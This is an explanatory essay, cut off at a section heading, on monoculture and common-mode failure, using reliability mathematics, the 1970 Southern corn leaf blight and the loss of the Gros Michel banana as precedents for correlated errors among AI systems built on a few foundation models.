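# Monoculture failures in agriculture, computing and finance as precedents for AI

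## What monoculture and common-mode failure mean

In farming, monoculture means growing one crop, or one variety of a crop, over a large area. A uniform field is cheaper to plant and harvest than a mixed one, and farmers usually choose the variety because it yields well. But a disease that can kill one of the plants can kill all of them. Computer security researchers borrowed the word for machines that run the same software, and legal scholars later used it for lenders whose credit-scoring methods had converged before the 2008 financial crisis. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) mentions both uses and applies the word to decision-makers who all rely on one algorithm. In this broad sense, a monoculture is any population whose members depend on the same trait, component or method to function, while the members of a polyculture depend on different ones.

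People now also apply the word "monoculture" to AI because so many products rest on a few foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others use or adapt for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A tutoring service, a coding assistant and a bank's document checker can all use the same model, which exposes all three to its flaws. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) counts foundation models among the sources of monoculture because they raise the odds of standardized errors.

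The older failures come up in arguments about AI safety partly because of a hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as people and institutions do. This helps only if the system doing the checking still works when the one it checks has failed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is skeptical of this hope in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that humans vary enormously, whereas AI developers broadly share their methods of training and alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend), and those methods "may fail in a correlated way". He adds that training is so expensive that every system may end up being derived from a very small number of base models.

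In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) grant that agriculture is the obvious comparison, but warn against using it to settle whether algorithmic monoculture is harmful. They review the usual objections to a single shared algorithm, mostly in hiring, and find monoculture less of a problem than its critics suppose. Any comparison should therefore specify what goes wrong in a monoculture and when.

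### One street, ten boilers

A street where all ten houses have the same model of gas boiler is a monoculture of boilers. Suppose the model has an outdoor drainpipe that is slightly too narrow, so that in a hard enough frost it freezes and the boiler shuts down. The narrow pipe is a shared susceptibility, a weakness that many units have in common and that does no harm until something sets it off. One night the temperature drops to minus fifteen, and all ten boilers shut down. The frost is the trigger, the event that turns a shared susceptibility into failure. The loss of all ten boilers is a common-mode failure, in which several units fail from one shared cause. If two boilers broke down in the same week, one from a worn pump and the other from a chewed cable, that would be a coincidence, because the causes are separate.

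By breakfast everyone has plugged in electric heaters. The extra load blows a fuse at the substation, and the power also goes off in the next street, where the houses have electric heating and no drainpipes. This second failure is a cascade, in which one unit's failure harms the next whether or not the two are alike. Fitting a different boiler in every house would have prevented the common-mode failure, but the substation would still have been undersized.

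Engineers who study the reliability of nuclear plants and factories have drawn the same distinctions for decades, usually under the name "common-cause failure". Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which makes several items susceptible to the same root cause. These correspond roughly to the trigger and the shared susceptibility. He also cites an older definition that requires common-cause failures to be "first-in-line", which rules out cascades. One event can include both common-cause failures and a cascade, as on the cold street, and then it is useful to work out which losses came from the shared cause and which from the cascade.

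Rausand points out that common-mode failures need not be simultaneous. Humidity in a room full of gas detectors will raise the failure rate of every one, but the detectors may fail a long time apart. Products can also be coupled by factors outside the products themselves. Rausand's list of typical coupling factors includes shared installation staff, maintenance procedures and location, so ten boilers of ten makes are still coupled if one careless fitter installed them all. In a handbook on risk assessment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. The same handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven type of pump, which used the same kind of seal although their drives differed.

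Monoculture is a condition and common-mode failure is an event, and each can occur without the other. A monoculture can go for years without a common-mode failure, while a flood can ruin boilers of many different makes at once because they are all in cellars.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

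Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a single cause that strikes all ten systems at once. Each system's 1% chance of failure then consists of about 0.9% from causes that affect only that system and 0.1% from the shared cause. The chance that all ten fail together is now about 0.1%, almost all of it from the shared cause. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause.

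| Share of failures from the common cause | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| All | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of failures is 0.1 in every row. A shared cause changes the spread of outcomes but not the average. It also makes trouble-free years slightly more common, so a monoculture's record so far can be a misleading guide to its risk.

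*Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course notes on the reliability of data centres, works through a close variant in which the shared cause produces only a hundredth as many failures as causes particular to one unit. The probability that all ten units fail is about 10⁻⁴. Once the shared cause dominates the risk of all the units failing together, adding spares brings little benefit, because an eleventh identical unit would fail with the other ten.

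The average stays the same here only because the example fixes each system's failure rate at 1%. In practice, people tend to adopt the common variety or program because it is better than what they had, so the average improves while the spread widens. The average can also get worse without any trigger, as Kleinberg and Raghavan prove for a model of hiring. Two firms, in random order, each pick one candidate from the same pool, using either a private ranking or a more accurate ranking that both can buy. If both buy it, the firm that picks second must take the next candidate on the same list. A private ranking would have given it an independent opinion, and when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on the new ranking is better on average than the runner-up on the one already used. Under the conditions they set out, each firm gains by adopting the shared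 ranking whatever the other does, but the two hires together are worse than if neither had adopted it. Monoculture causes this harm through competition for the same candidates, not through common-mode failure.

### The effective number of independent units

A single figure can summarize how much independence a group has left. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two units, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together). For N independent units, the variance of the fraction that fails, a standard measure of spread, is one unit's variance divided by N. When every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N−1)r. The group is therefore as variable as a smaller group of independent units, whose size is

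N / (1 + (N−1)r).

Ten units at r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent units. As N grows, this figure approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of units counts as more than two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) states the same limit for panels of AI models that vote on whether an answer is good. As long as the models' errors stay positively correlated, adding more models can add only a limited amount of independent evidence.

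The formula is useful for describing the ordinary spread of outcomes, but much less useful for judging the extreme case. In the example where a tenth of failures had a shared cause, r is about 0.1 and the ten systems count as 5.3, but the chance of losing all ten rises by a factor of 10¹⁷. The formula also depends on an r that must be estimated, usually from past failures, and a shared susceptibility doesn't show up in those until something first triggers it. Ten mild winters would have put the estimated correlation between those boilers near zero. The Southern corn leaf blight that spread through American maize in 1970 exploited a hidden susceptibility of this kind.

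The formula also treats every unit as equally important, which is more reasonable for ten pumps than for a market where one supplier has half the customers. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Since 1/0.38 is about 2.6, the market is as diverse as one with 2.6 equal suppliers, but only if the suppliers fail independently and are equally risky.

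Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, sets out the general version. His case is a population of farms, each of which takes its fertilizer doses from one of several prediction models. Every dose contains an error peculiar to the farm and an error common to all the farms on that model. Across thousands of farms the peculiar errors cancel out, and the common ones do not. What remains is

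the sum, over every pair of models i and j, of qᵢ × qⱼ × cᵢⱼ,

where q is a model's share of the farms and cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two models' common errors (their correlation multiplied by the typical size of each error). The sum includes each model paired with itself. If the models are independent and equally risky, only those self-pairs survive and the result is proportional to the HHI. If the shares are equal and every pair has the same correlation, the result is the effective-number formula again.

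The covariance terms can easily matter more than the shares, so counting suppliers or measuring their shares is not enough to determine how exposed a market is. If the three suppliers above have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their effective number drops from 2.6 to about 1.4. A regulator who equalized their shares would raise it only to 1.5. Halving the correlation and leaving the shares unchanged would raise it to almost 1.9.

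### When the spread matters

If ten failures in one year cost ten times as much as one failure, a risk-neutral owner has no reason to care whether they happen together. The case against monoculture therefore needs another reason, and there are several possible ones.

The simplest case is a loss that grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose damage rises with the square of the number of systems down. In the ten-system example, the expected number of failures is always 0.1 a year, but the expected damage is 0.11 units a year if failures are independent, 0.20 if a tenth of them share a cause, and 1.0 if all of them do. Belgaid includes a squared penalty in his model because he reasons that many farms erring in the same direction do harm that scattered errors would not. Spreading farms across three models, with a cap on lost accuracy, then cuts the modelled loss by between 11% and 42%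 in five Moroccan cereal systems. These figures illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates, since he assumed the size of the penalty and the common share of the error. The benefit disappears if the penalty is zero, because spreading farms evenly across the models then only reduces accuracy. There is also no material gain when the correlation between the models' common errors is 0.95 or above.

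Spare capacity works in a similar way, except that the damage rises sharply once failures exceed the reserve. One cold household can go next door, and a heating engineer can mend two boilers in a day, but neither helps much when every boiler on the street has failed. If the operator of the ten systems keeps enough in reserve to cover three failures, independent failures will exceed the reserve about twice in a million years. When a tenth of failures share a cause, that rises to about once in a thousand years. The NRC has found something similar in its reviews of faults at nuclear plants. Often, a substantial part of what makes a fault serious is that it raises the potential for a common-cause failure.

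The remaining case is the one Amodei has in mind, where the units exist to catch one another's errors. Here correlation does change the average number of errors that get through. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss independently, 1% of errors get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, so the second checker catches a little under half of what the first missed, rather than the nine tenths its owner may have expected. Checkers can be correlated even without a common supplier, since programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs.

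*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among AI models of 2024 and 2025. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and marked the answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Some of the overlap could reflect hard or ambiguous questions, and the human majority can be wrong. Difficulty, as measured by how much the annotators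 disagreed, explained 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% on a finer grading. On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

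## A hidden shared trait: the Southern corn leaf blight of 1970

In the summer of 1970 a fungal disease, Southern corn leaf blight, cut the American corn harvest by roughly 15%. Farmers were growing many hybrids, from competing seed companies and different parent lines. But the companies had made most of the seed by the same labor-saving method, which left the plants with one trait in common. A new form of the fungus devastated plants with that trait and did far less harm to the rest.

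### How most of the crop came to share one cytoplasm

Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, each made nearly uniform by generations of self-pollination. By the end of the 1930s, farmers in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern states that grow most of the country's corn, planted no other kind of corn, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

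Making hybrid corn seed used to take a lot of labor. Each corn plant has a male tassel at the top, which sheds pollen, and female silks on the ears, which catch it. A seed company plants rows of one inbred line beside rows of another, and the ears in the "female" rows must receive pollen only from the "male" rows. So crews walked the fields and pulled the tassels off the female plants by hand, which is called detasseling.

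In the 1940s breeders found corn of a Texas variety that produced no working pollen. This trait, called cytoplasmic male sterility, comes from genes in the mitochondria, which lie in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Female rows with Texas cytoplasm needed no detasseling, and a gene from the other parent restored the pollen in the hybrid, so farmers' fields still set grain. Other sources of male sterility existed, but the Texas one became popular because its sterility didn't break down in hot weather, as Shike explains in *When the Corn Died*.

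Plants inherit their mitochondria almost entirely from the mother. A breeder could therefore put the Texas cytoplasm into any inbred line by crossing a male-sterile Texas plant with pollen from that line, crossing the offspring with pollen from the same line, and repeating. Each round halves the share of nuclear genes from the Texas plant, so less than 1% is left after seven rounds, while the cytoplasm stays the same. The result is the original inbred line, except that it makes no pollen.

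Breeders did this with more and more of their best lines during the 1960s, according to *Cochliobolus heterostrophus race T strain C4*, from the Joint Genome Institute (JGI). Every hybrid with one of these lines as its mother had the same type of mitochondria, whatever its nuclear genes. *The Corn Blight Problem*, by Bauer of Purdue University, reports that an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn had Texas cytoplasm by 1970.

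The number of corn hybrids overstated the crop's diversity. Hybrids that used just six inbred lines covered at least 71% of corn land in 1969, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). Those six lines differed in their nuclear genes, but the crop's cytoplasm hardly varied. If 87.5% of the crop had the Texas type and the rest had one normal type, the crop's effective diversity, based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, was about 1.3 cytoplasms.

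The National Research Council also distinguishes uniformity from vulnerability. A uniform crop is vulnerable only if its plants share a trait that makes them susceptible to something, and a varied population can be vulnerable too. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, yet a fungus virtually destroyed them because they were all susceptible to it. The Council considers such cases unusual and says that, more often, the varieties at risk are close relatives that all depend on the same gene for resistance.

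### How the toxin kills the cell

The weakness in Texas corn comes from a single protein, URF13, which normal corn doesn't make. *The Role of Non-Coding RNAs in Cytoplasmic Male Sterility in Flowering Plants* reports that its gene arose by accident inside the mitochondrion, when at least seven rearrangements joined pieces of two ordinary genes. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* notes that about 88% of the protein's sequence comes from DNA that normally codes for no protein. URF13 sits in the mitochondrion's inner membrane. Biologists don't know exactly how it stops the plant from making pollen, though they have seen mitochondria degenerate in the tissue that feeds the developing pollen grains.

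The new form of the fungus, race T, makes a small molecule called T-toxin that acts on URF13. A mitochondrion makes usable energy by keeping an electrical charge across its inner membrane, much as a battery does. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* (2026) describes how URF13 forms pores in that membrane when it binds certain molecules, which drains the charge and kills the cell. The fungus lives on the dead tissue. Tan spots appear on the lower leaves, grow and merge, and in weather that favors the fungus a very susceptible plant can die in 10 to 14 days.

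The damage requires both T-toxin and URF13. Normal corn has no URF13, and Texas corn grows well without the toxin. The older form of the fungus, race O, makes no T-toxin, and until 1969 Americans regarded the disease as minor. Seed companies could therefore use Texas cytoplasm for years without seeing any harm. They also couldn't have bred out the weakness in the usual way while keeping the sterility, because the same gene caused both.

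### Where race T came from

Clifford Hardin, the secretary of agriculture, told President Nixon in September 1970 that the disease owed its new strength to "an unforeseen mutation". Later genetic work points to a larger change than "mutation" suggests. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, compared the two races and found that race T has about a million letters of DNA that race O lacks. That extra DNA includes ten known toxin genes, on two chromosomes that have swapped segments. Neither race O nor any of the more than fifty related species has these genes, but most of them are found clustered together in ten unrelated fungi. Haridas and colleagues suspect that race T acquired the genes from a foreign source, still unidentified.

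Nor does anyone know when this happened. Race T may have evolved shortly before the epidemic, or it may have been "lurking" in the field for a long time, in JGI's words. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, favor an ancient origin for the toxin genes themselves. They also mention that a second fungus, whose toxin selectively harms the same corn, appeared at about the same time as Race T. A vast area of Texas corn would have favored any fungus that could exploit URF13, whether new or previously rare, so the crop itself may have helped to bring about the attack, though the timing of the two fungi could be a coincidence.

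### The warnings

The first reports came from the Philippines. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new race there to 1961. Doyle (1985), in *Altered Harvest*, a book critical of the seed industry, writes that two Philippine breeders saw the fungus ravage some of their hybrids as early as 1957 and published reports in 1962 and 1965. The parent lines of these hybrids had come from the United States and had Texas cytoplasm.

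At least two Americans followed this up. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid corn company, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no difference between the cytoplasms in the United States, and he suggested that Philippine conditions might have weakened the plants. In 1963, A. L. Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues had exposed the same inbred lines, in both normal and Texas cytoplasm, to the fungus. They found no difference and did not publish. But they hadn't used race T, so their result didn't show whether the strain in the Philippines was more harmful to Texas corn.

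A better experiment, on the other fungus, came from Wisconsin. In the fall of 1967 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the state university, examined sick corn near a research station. The following year the disease, yellow leaf blight, hit seed producers across the state. In their crossing fields the female plants, which had Texas cytoplasm, were badly blighted, while the males were nearly healthy. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny planted pairs of inbreds that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the Texas plants were susceptible. At a meeting of seed producers that fall, the chief distributor of inbred seed asked Worf, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" after he suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites.

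Worf wrote this account in 2020, 50 years later, and it reflects well on him. But in 1970 he and Arny did publish on yellow leaf blight and the reactions of different inbreds, and at least one company seems to have noticed trouble too. Doyle reports that Funk Brothers saw its popular hybrids becoming more vulnerable in 1968 and switched back to an older kind.

Race T was in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa by 1969. Hooker isolated it from an Illinois field that September, but the seed for 1970 had already been produced. In the spring of 1970 he wrote that although American hybrids came from many inbred lines, their cytoplasm was essentially uniform. He warned that "a majority of America's most valuable crop is now uniformly susceptible" to a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic. According to Doyle, the paper did not appear until August.

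### From Florida to the Corn Belt

The 1970 outbreak was first reported in February near Belle Glade, in southern Florida. By mid-May southern Alabama and Mississippi had heavy infestations, and by June 18 the disease covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi. The fungus could start reproducing within sixty hours of landing on a plant and produced a new generation every ten days. Damp winds carried the spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, then into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. On August 1 the Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record crop, and by late August the spores had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

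Unlike boilers on a street that all stop in one night's frost, the sick fields infected one another with spores, as in a cascade. But only fields with the shared susceptibility passed on much of the damage, so the blight was a common-mode failure in which the failing units helped to spread the trigger. A purer cascade followed in the commodity markets, where hog, cattle and poultry prices rose in August because traders expected feed to cost more, although no animals had been infected.

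One field in Indiana was an accidental experiment. Terry Williams, a new research scientist at Pioneer, gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres of a hybrid that the company hadn't yet put into Texas cytoplasm. The field "so stood out on the landscape", he told Shike, that farmers drove from all over to ask what the family had done differently.

### How much corn the blight destroyed

The usual estimate of the crop loss is 15%, but it depends on the baseline. Bauer compares the harvest with the July 1 forecast, while Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, compares it with the previous year's yield.

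| Account | Compared with | Harvest of 1970 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer, yield | Forecast of 83.1 bushels an acre | 71.7 bushels an acre | 13.7% |
| Bauer, total crop | Forecast of 4.8 billion bushels | About 4.1 billion bushels | 14.6% |
| Doyle, yield | 83.9 bushels an acre, baseline not given | 71.7 bushels an acre | 14.5% |
| Pataky, yield | Previous year's average | Not given | 16% |

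Bauer reports the fall in yield as 15%, although his own numbers come to about 14%. Doyle also gives 15%, but he writes that the country lost 1.02 billion bushels, which would be more than a fifth of the forecast crop. Shike writes that the blight "ravaged" an estimated 25% of the crop, which may be a looser measure of how much corn it damaged.

None of these numbers measures the effect of the blight alone. The shortfall of about 700 million bushels includes losses from severe drought in some areas, so it overstates the damage from the fungus there. But northern states had above-normal yields that year, which hid some of the damage in the national average. Pataky calls the disease "largely responsible" for the drop.

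*Blight is right*, a blog post on crop diversity, responds to a challenge from a reader who had once shown a seminar some seventy years of American corn yields with the dates removed. Nobody could pick out 1970. The post concedes that the year doesn't look extraordinary on such a chart, and that even with the long upward trend removed, the drop in yield looks smaller than those from the 1988 drought and the 1993 floods. It still defends the usual account of the blight, arguing that the weather in 1970 was fine. That claim is hard to reconcile with the drought in the western Corn Belt that year, so the fungus may not have caused all of even this modest drop.

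Some farmers lost nearly everything, far more than the national average. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and Williams recalled yields of 10 to 15 bushels an acre in poorly drained fields. The United States had grain reserves and other food, but the biologist H. Garrison Wilkes observed that a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

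### Three conditions and the question of blame

A plant disease becomes an epidemic only when a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and suitable weather coincide. In 1970 these were Texas corn, race T and a warm, damp season across much of the country. Bauer argues that the blight would not have spread widely without all three. The record supports him on the weather. Drought held the disease back in the western Corn Belt, and in 1971 a cool, dry midsummer did more to contain it than the resistant seed that farmers had managed to get.

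If all three conditions were necessary, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the loss, but one can still ask which conditions people could have changed and whether they should have known to change them.

The best-known explanation of the epidemic is in the National Academy of Sciences report *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). Its committee attributed the epidemic to "a quirk in the technology" that had made American corn plants as alike as identical twins. It also warned that most other major crops were "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable", and that strong economic and legislative forces kept them so. Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984) lists the committee's recommendations: more widely grown varieties of each crop, more genetic diversity among those varieties and in breeding stocks, and more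 government effort to collect and store rare types.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, describe the blight as an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient. They deny that the industry made a "grievous error" and object to fifty years of literature and textbooks that present the blight as a catastrophic mistake by breeders and seed companies.

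The two accounts agree on the cause, since Balint-Kurti and Pataky also attribute the epidemic to the widespread use of Texas cytoplasm and a new race of the fungus that was extremely virulent on it. The phrase "a quirk in the technology" is also not much of an accusation. The committee excused scientists for not drawing a wider warning from the Philippine outbreaks, which annoyed Doyle. The charge of a grievous error fits some later retellings better than it fits the committee.

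They do differ on how much to generalize. The dispute over blame also raises the question of how much anyone could have known. Up to 1967 the case for bad luck is strong. In almost every other known crop disease, resistance depended on genes in the nucleus, so pathologists had little reason to worry about a uniform cytoplasm. When the Philippine reports suggested otherwise, Hooker ran a sensible test and found nothing, though a test with the Philippine strain would have been far more informative.

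After the fall of 1968 the case is weaker. Worf had shown with matched plants that Texas cytoplasm could make corn susceptible to a fungus, and the companies still had the 1969 season to grow different seed for 1970. But his results concerned another disease, and he had recommended a change only for vulnerable sites. Hooker said in 1971 that the companies had not known of the danger from race T in time to warn customers or alter their methods for the 1970 season. He knew the subject well but was not a neutral witness, since his own negative test was part of the events in question. Iowa farmers sued some sixty seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the weakness before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. The state supreme court rejected the case as a class action, and some farmers later received settlements of their court costs in individual suits. These outcomes provide little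 evidence of what the companies knew.

The evidence suggests that bad luck explains the timing of race T's appearance in 1969, but not the size of the loss. Seed companies, each for good commercial reasons, had put the same cytoplasm into nearly the whole crop, and that determined how much corn the fungus could destroy. Even its appearance may have been less of a fluke than it looks, if two different fungi exploited the same weakness within a few years.

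Whether the blight was "unusual" is harder to judge, because famous epidemics leave out all the uniform crops that never had one. In Duvick's 1981 survey of plant breeders, 10% thought genetic vulnerability was a serious problem in their crop, 44% had some concern and 46% thought it was not serious. Only 5% of corn breeders called it serious. Breeders know their crops well, but they were also judging their own work.

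The committee's remedies also need some care, because more varieties would not have helped in 1970 if companies had produced those with Texas cytoplasm too. The crop needed diversity in that particular trait, but corn plants share thousands of traits, nearly all of them harmless, and nobody can diversify every one. Even without knowing about URF13 or the toxin, though, there was reason to look harder at this one, because when a trait is new to a crop and already in most of it, much of the harvest depends on something with a short record of safety. JGI points to a parallel in oats, where breeders introduced a gene that turned out to be essential for susceptibility to a relative of the corn fungus. In both crops the epidemic came within thirty years of the gene's introduction, though two cases are not enough to establish a rule.

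## Identical plants: the loss of the Gros Michel banana, and trials of mixed planting

Nearly all export bananas in the early twentieth century were Gros Michel, and every Gros Michel plant is a copy of the same original. They therefore had practically everything in common, whereas the corn hybrids of 1970 shared one dangerous trait but differed in many others. Between the 1890s and the 1950s, a soil fungus ruined one plantation after another in tropical America, until the fruit companies gave up the variety.

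### Why the trade grew one clone

Most edible bananas set fruit without pollination and have no seeds to sow, so growers replant a piece of the underground stem, or a sucker, the side shoot that grows from it. The new plant has the same genes as the old one, apart from rare mutations. Ploetz (2005), in *Panama Disease*, puts the number of cultivated varieties at about 1,000, in 50 subgroups, but each variety is a clone, and the exporters used only one.

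Growers favored Gros Michel because it produced huge bunches of large, flavorful fruit that withstood rough handling. Workers could load whole bunches onto railroad cars and steamships, and the fruit could stay on the stalk until a customer bought it. The Cavendish varieties that later replaced it need washing, boxing and far gentler treatment. Gros Michel, better ships and new railroads helped turn bananas from a luxury into "the poor man's fruit" by 1905.

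### Sixty years of wilt

The disease is called Fusarium wilt, or Panama disease, after one of the first countries to suffer major epidemics. According to *Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Dita, Barquero and colleagues, 2018), spores in the soil germinate near a banana root, and the fungus enters through the fine feeder roots. It grows into the underground stem and clogs the vessels that carry water to the leaves, which turn yellow and wilt. Race 1, the form of the fungus that destroyed the Gros Michel plantations, was extremely virulent on that variety.

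The fungus hardly moves through soil on its own, so it depended on people and water to carry it. An infected plant passes it on to its suckers, which usually look healthy. A company that took suckers from an old plantation to start a new one could therefore plant the disease along with the crop. Joseph Bancroft had recognized this danger in 1876, in the first report of the disease, from Australia. He recommended checking inside healthy-looking suckers before planting them.

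The fungus's thick-walled resting spores can survive in the soil for more than 20 years, and researchers have also found race 1 in several Central American weeds that showed no symptoms. Leaving a plantation to grow wild therefore did not guarantee that bananas could return to it, so the companies cleared new land instead. They had cut their first plantations out of rainforest on well-drained river soils, and for decades they could find more such land to clear. According to Ploetz, the trade remained highly profitable during this time. But by the 1950s the fungus had infested most of the best banana soils, and uninfested virgin land was becoming rare.

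Ploetz reports that the Ulua Valley in Honduras lost 30,000 hectares between 1940 and 1960, and that within a decade the disease wiped out operations of 4,000 hectares in Suriname and 6,000 hectares around Quepos, in Costa Rica. He puts losses from the disease up to 1960 at roughly $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars, including the high cost of establishing plantations. This rough total leaves out unemployment, abandoned villages and income that the growers never earned.

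The uniformity of a crop affects how much of it can fail, but is a poor predictor of how quickly it will fail. Corn blight spread from Florida to Minnesota in about six months, while Fusarium wilt took decades to spread through the banana plantations, although the bananas were far more uniform than the corn. This was mainly because wind carried the corn blight spores across the country, whereas the banana fungus depended on contaminated suckers, boots or floodwater to spread.

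A slow failure isn't necessarily easier to deal with. Corn farmers buy new seed every year, so they could switch to seed with a different cytoplasm as soon as seed companies had produced enough of it. But infested banana land stayed unsuitable for Gros Michel long after the sick plants were gone. The banana companies had decades of warning, but they used much of that time to plant more Gros Michel, because a new plantation could still be profitable as long as there was clean land.

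### How much of the loss came from uniformity

Ploetz calls the epidemics "a prime example" of the risks of crop monoculture, but he argues that the fame of the Gros Michel story has obscured the damage to other bananas. He writes that the wilt attacks diverse clones, many of them as susceptible as Gros Michel. Race 1 has eliminated Silk, perhaps the most prized dessert banana, from many areas. Pisang Awak, which makes up more than 70% of Thailand's bananas, is also very susceptible. In 1928 breeders in Trinidad released a hybrid as a resistant replacement for Gros Michel, but it later succumbed in Honduras.

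A plantation of Gros Michel, Silk and Pisang Awak would have looked diverse, but race 1 could have infected all three varieties. Their shared susceptibility to this fungus made them uniform in the way that mattered, as shared cytoplasm did in corn. Planting some Cavendish among them would have helped, since Cavendish grew for decades in the same soils where Gros Michel had died.

Complete genetic identity did add two problems. A field of clones contains no unusually resistant plants to breed from, except for the occasional mutant. Genetic identity also made susceptibility harder to fix. Corn breeders could go back to normal cytoplasm and keep the rest of a good hybrid, but Gros Michel is nearly sterile and hard to improve by crossing, so the exporters had to give up the whole variety, including the tough fruit they had built their shipping around.

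Factors unrelated to genes also contributed. Infected planting stock carried the fungus to new land, and growing bananas on the same ground year after year let it build up. A sucker cut from an infected plant can carry the disease as well as the plant's genes, but a grower who propagated ten different varieties from suckers would have run the same risk. Today's growers can also start with laboratory-raised plantlets, which are just as identical as suckers and much less likely to carry the fungus.

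The best evidence that these other causes mattered is that farmers still grow Gros Michel. Dita and colleagues report that growers in Colombia produce it for two crop cycles and then move on, before the fungus builds up in the soil. These growers' plants are as uniform as the old companies' were. Cavendish, meanwhile, thrived for decades in large, continuous plantations on infested soil. So neither a susceptible clone nor the companies' way of farming would have caused the collapse alone. Assigning each a percentage of the loss would be a mistake, as it would be for the three conditions behind the corn blight.

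### Rice in Yunnan and corn in Georgia

Experiments can separate the effect of diversity from other differences between farms. In the best-known trial, Zhu Youyong and colleagues worked with farmers in Yunnan, in southwestern China, to control rice blast, a fungal disease. They published the results in *Nature* in 2000 and described them again in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, edited by Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001). Local farmers grew sticky rice, which was valuable but highly susceptible to blast, and hybrid rice, which was fairly resistant.

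The first attempt, in 1997, put different varieties in neighboring small fields, and disease was severe wherever the variety was susceptible. In another village in the same county, farmers instead planted a row of sticky rice between every four rows of hybrid rice, as some of them had been doing since about 1983, and the blast largely disappeared.

The researchers then tested the farmers' version in all the rice fields of five townships (812 hectares) in 1998, and on 3,342 hectares in ten townships in 1999. At 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, they divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone, and measured how much of the grain-bearing part of the plants the disease had killed.

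In 1998, blast on the sticky rice was 94% to 99% less severe in the mixture than in plots of sticky rice alone. Blast on the hybrid rice was only 1% to 25% less severe that year, but 59% less severe on average in 1999. By the second year, the farmers did not need to spray the leaves with fungicide. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the work, reports that sticky rice yields rose by 89%.

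Mixed fields also produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than hybrid rice alone, depending on the varieties. The farmers had added the sticky rice as an extra row without removing any hybrid plants, so some of the gain came from having more plants in the field. This slightly inflates the benefit of mixing for yield, but not for disease.

An earlier experiment on the corn blight itself had a less encouraging result. In Georgia in 1971, the year after the epidemic, Sumner and Littrell tested blends of corn with Texas and normal cytoplasm (*Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations*, 1974). Yield losses were directly proportional to the percentage of susceptible Texas plants, so the normal plants gave their neighbors no detectable protection.

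Even a blend like this helps a farmer who doesn't know which of two varieties will be susceptible. Planting half of each leaves the average loss unchanged but rules out losing everything. Corn growers before 1970 didn't know which varieties would be susceptible. The Yunnan mixture also reduced the average loss.

### Why mixing sometimes does more than dilute

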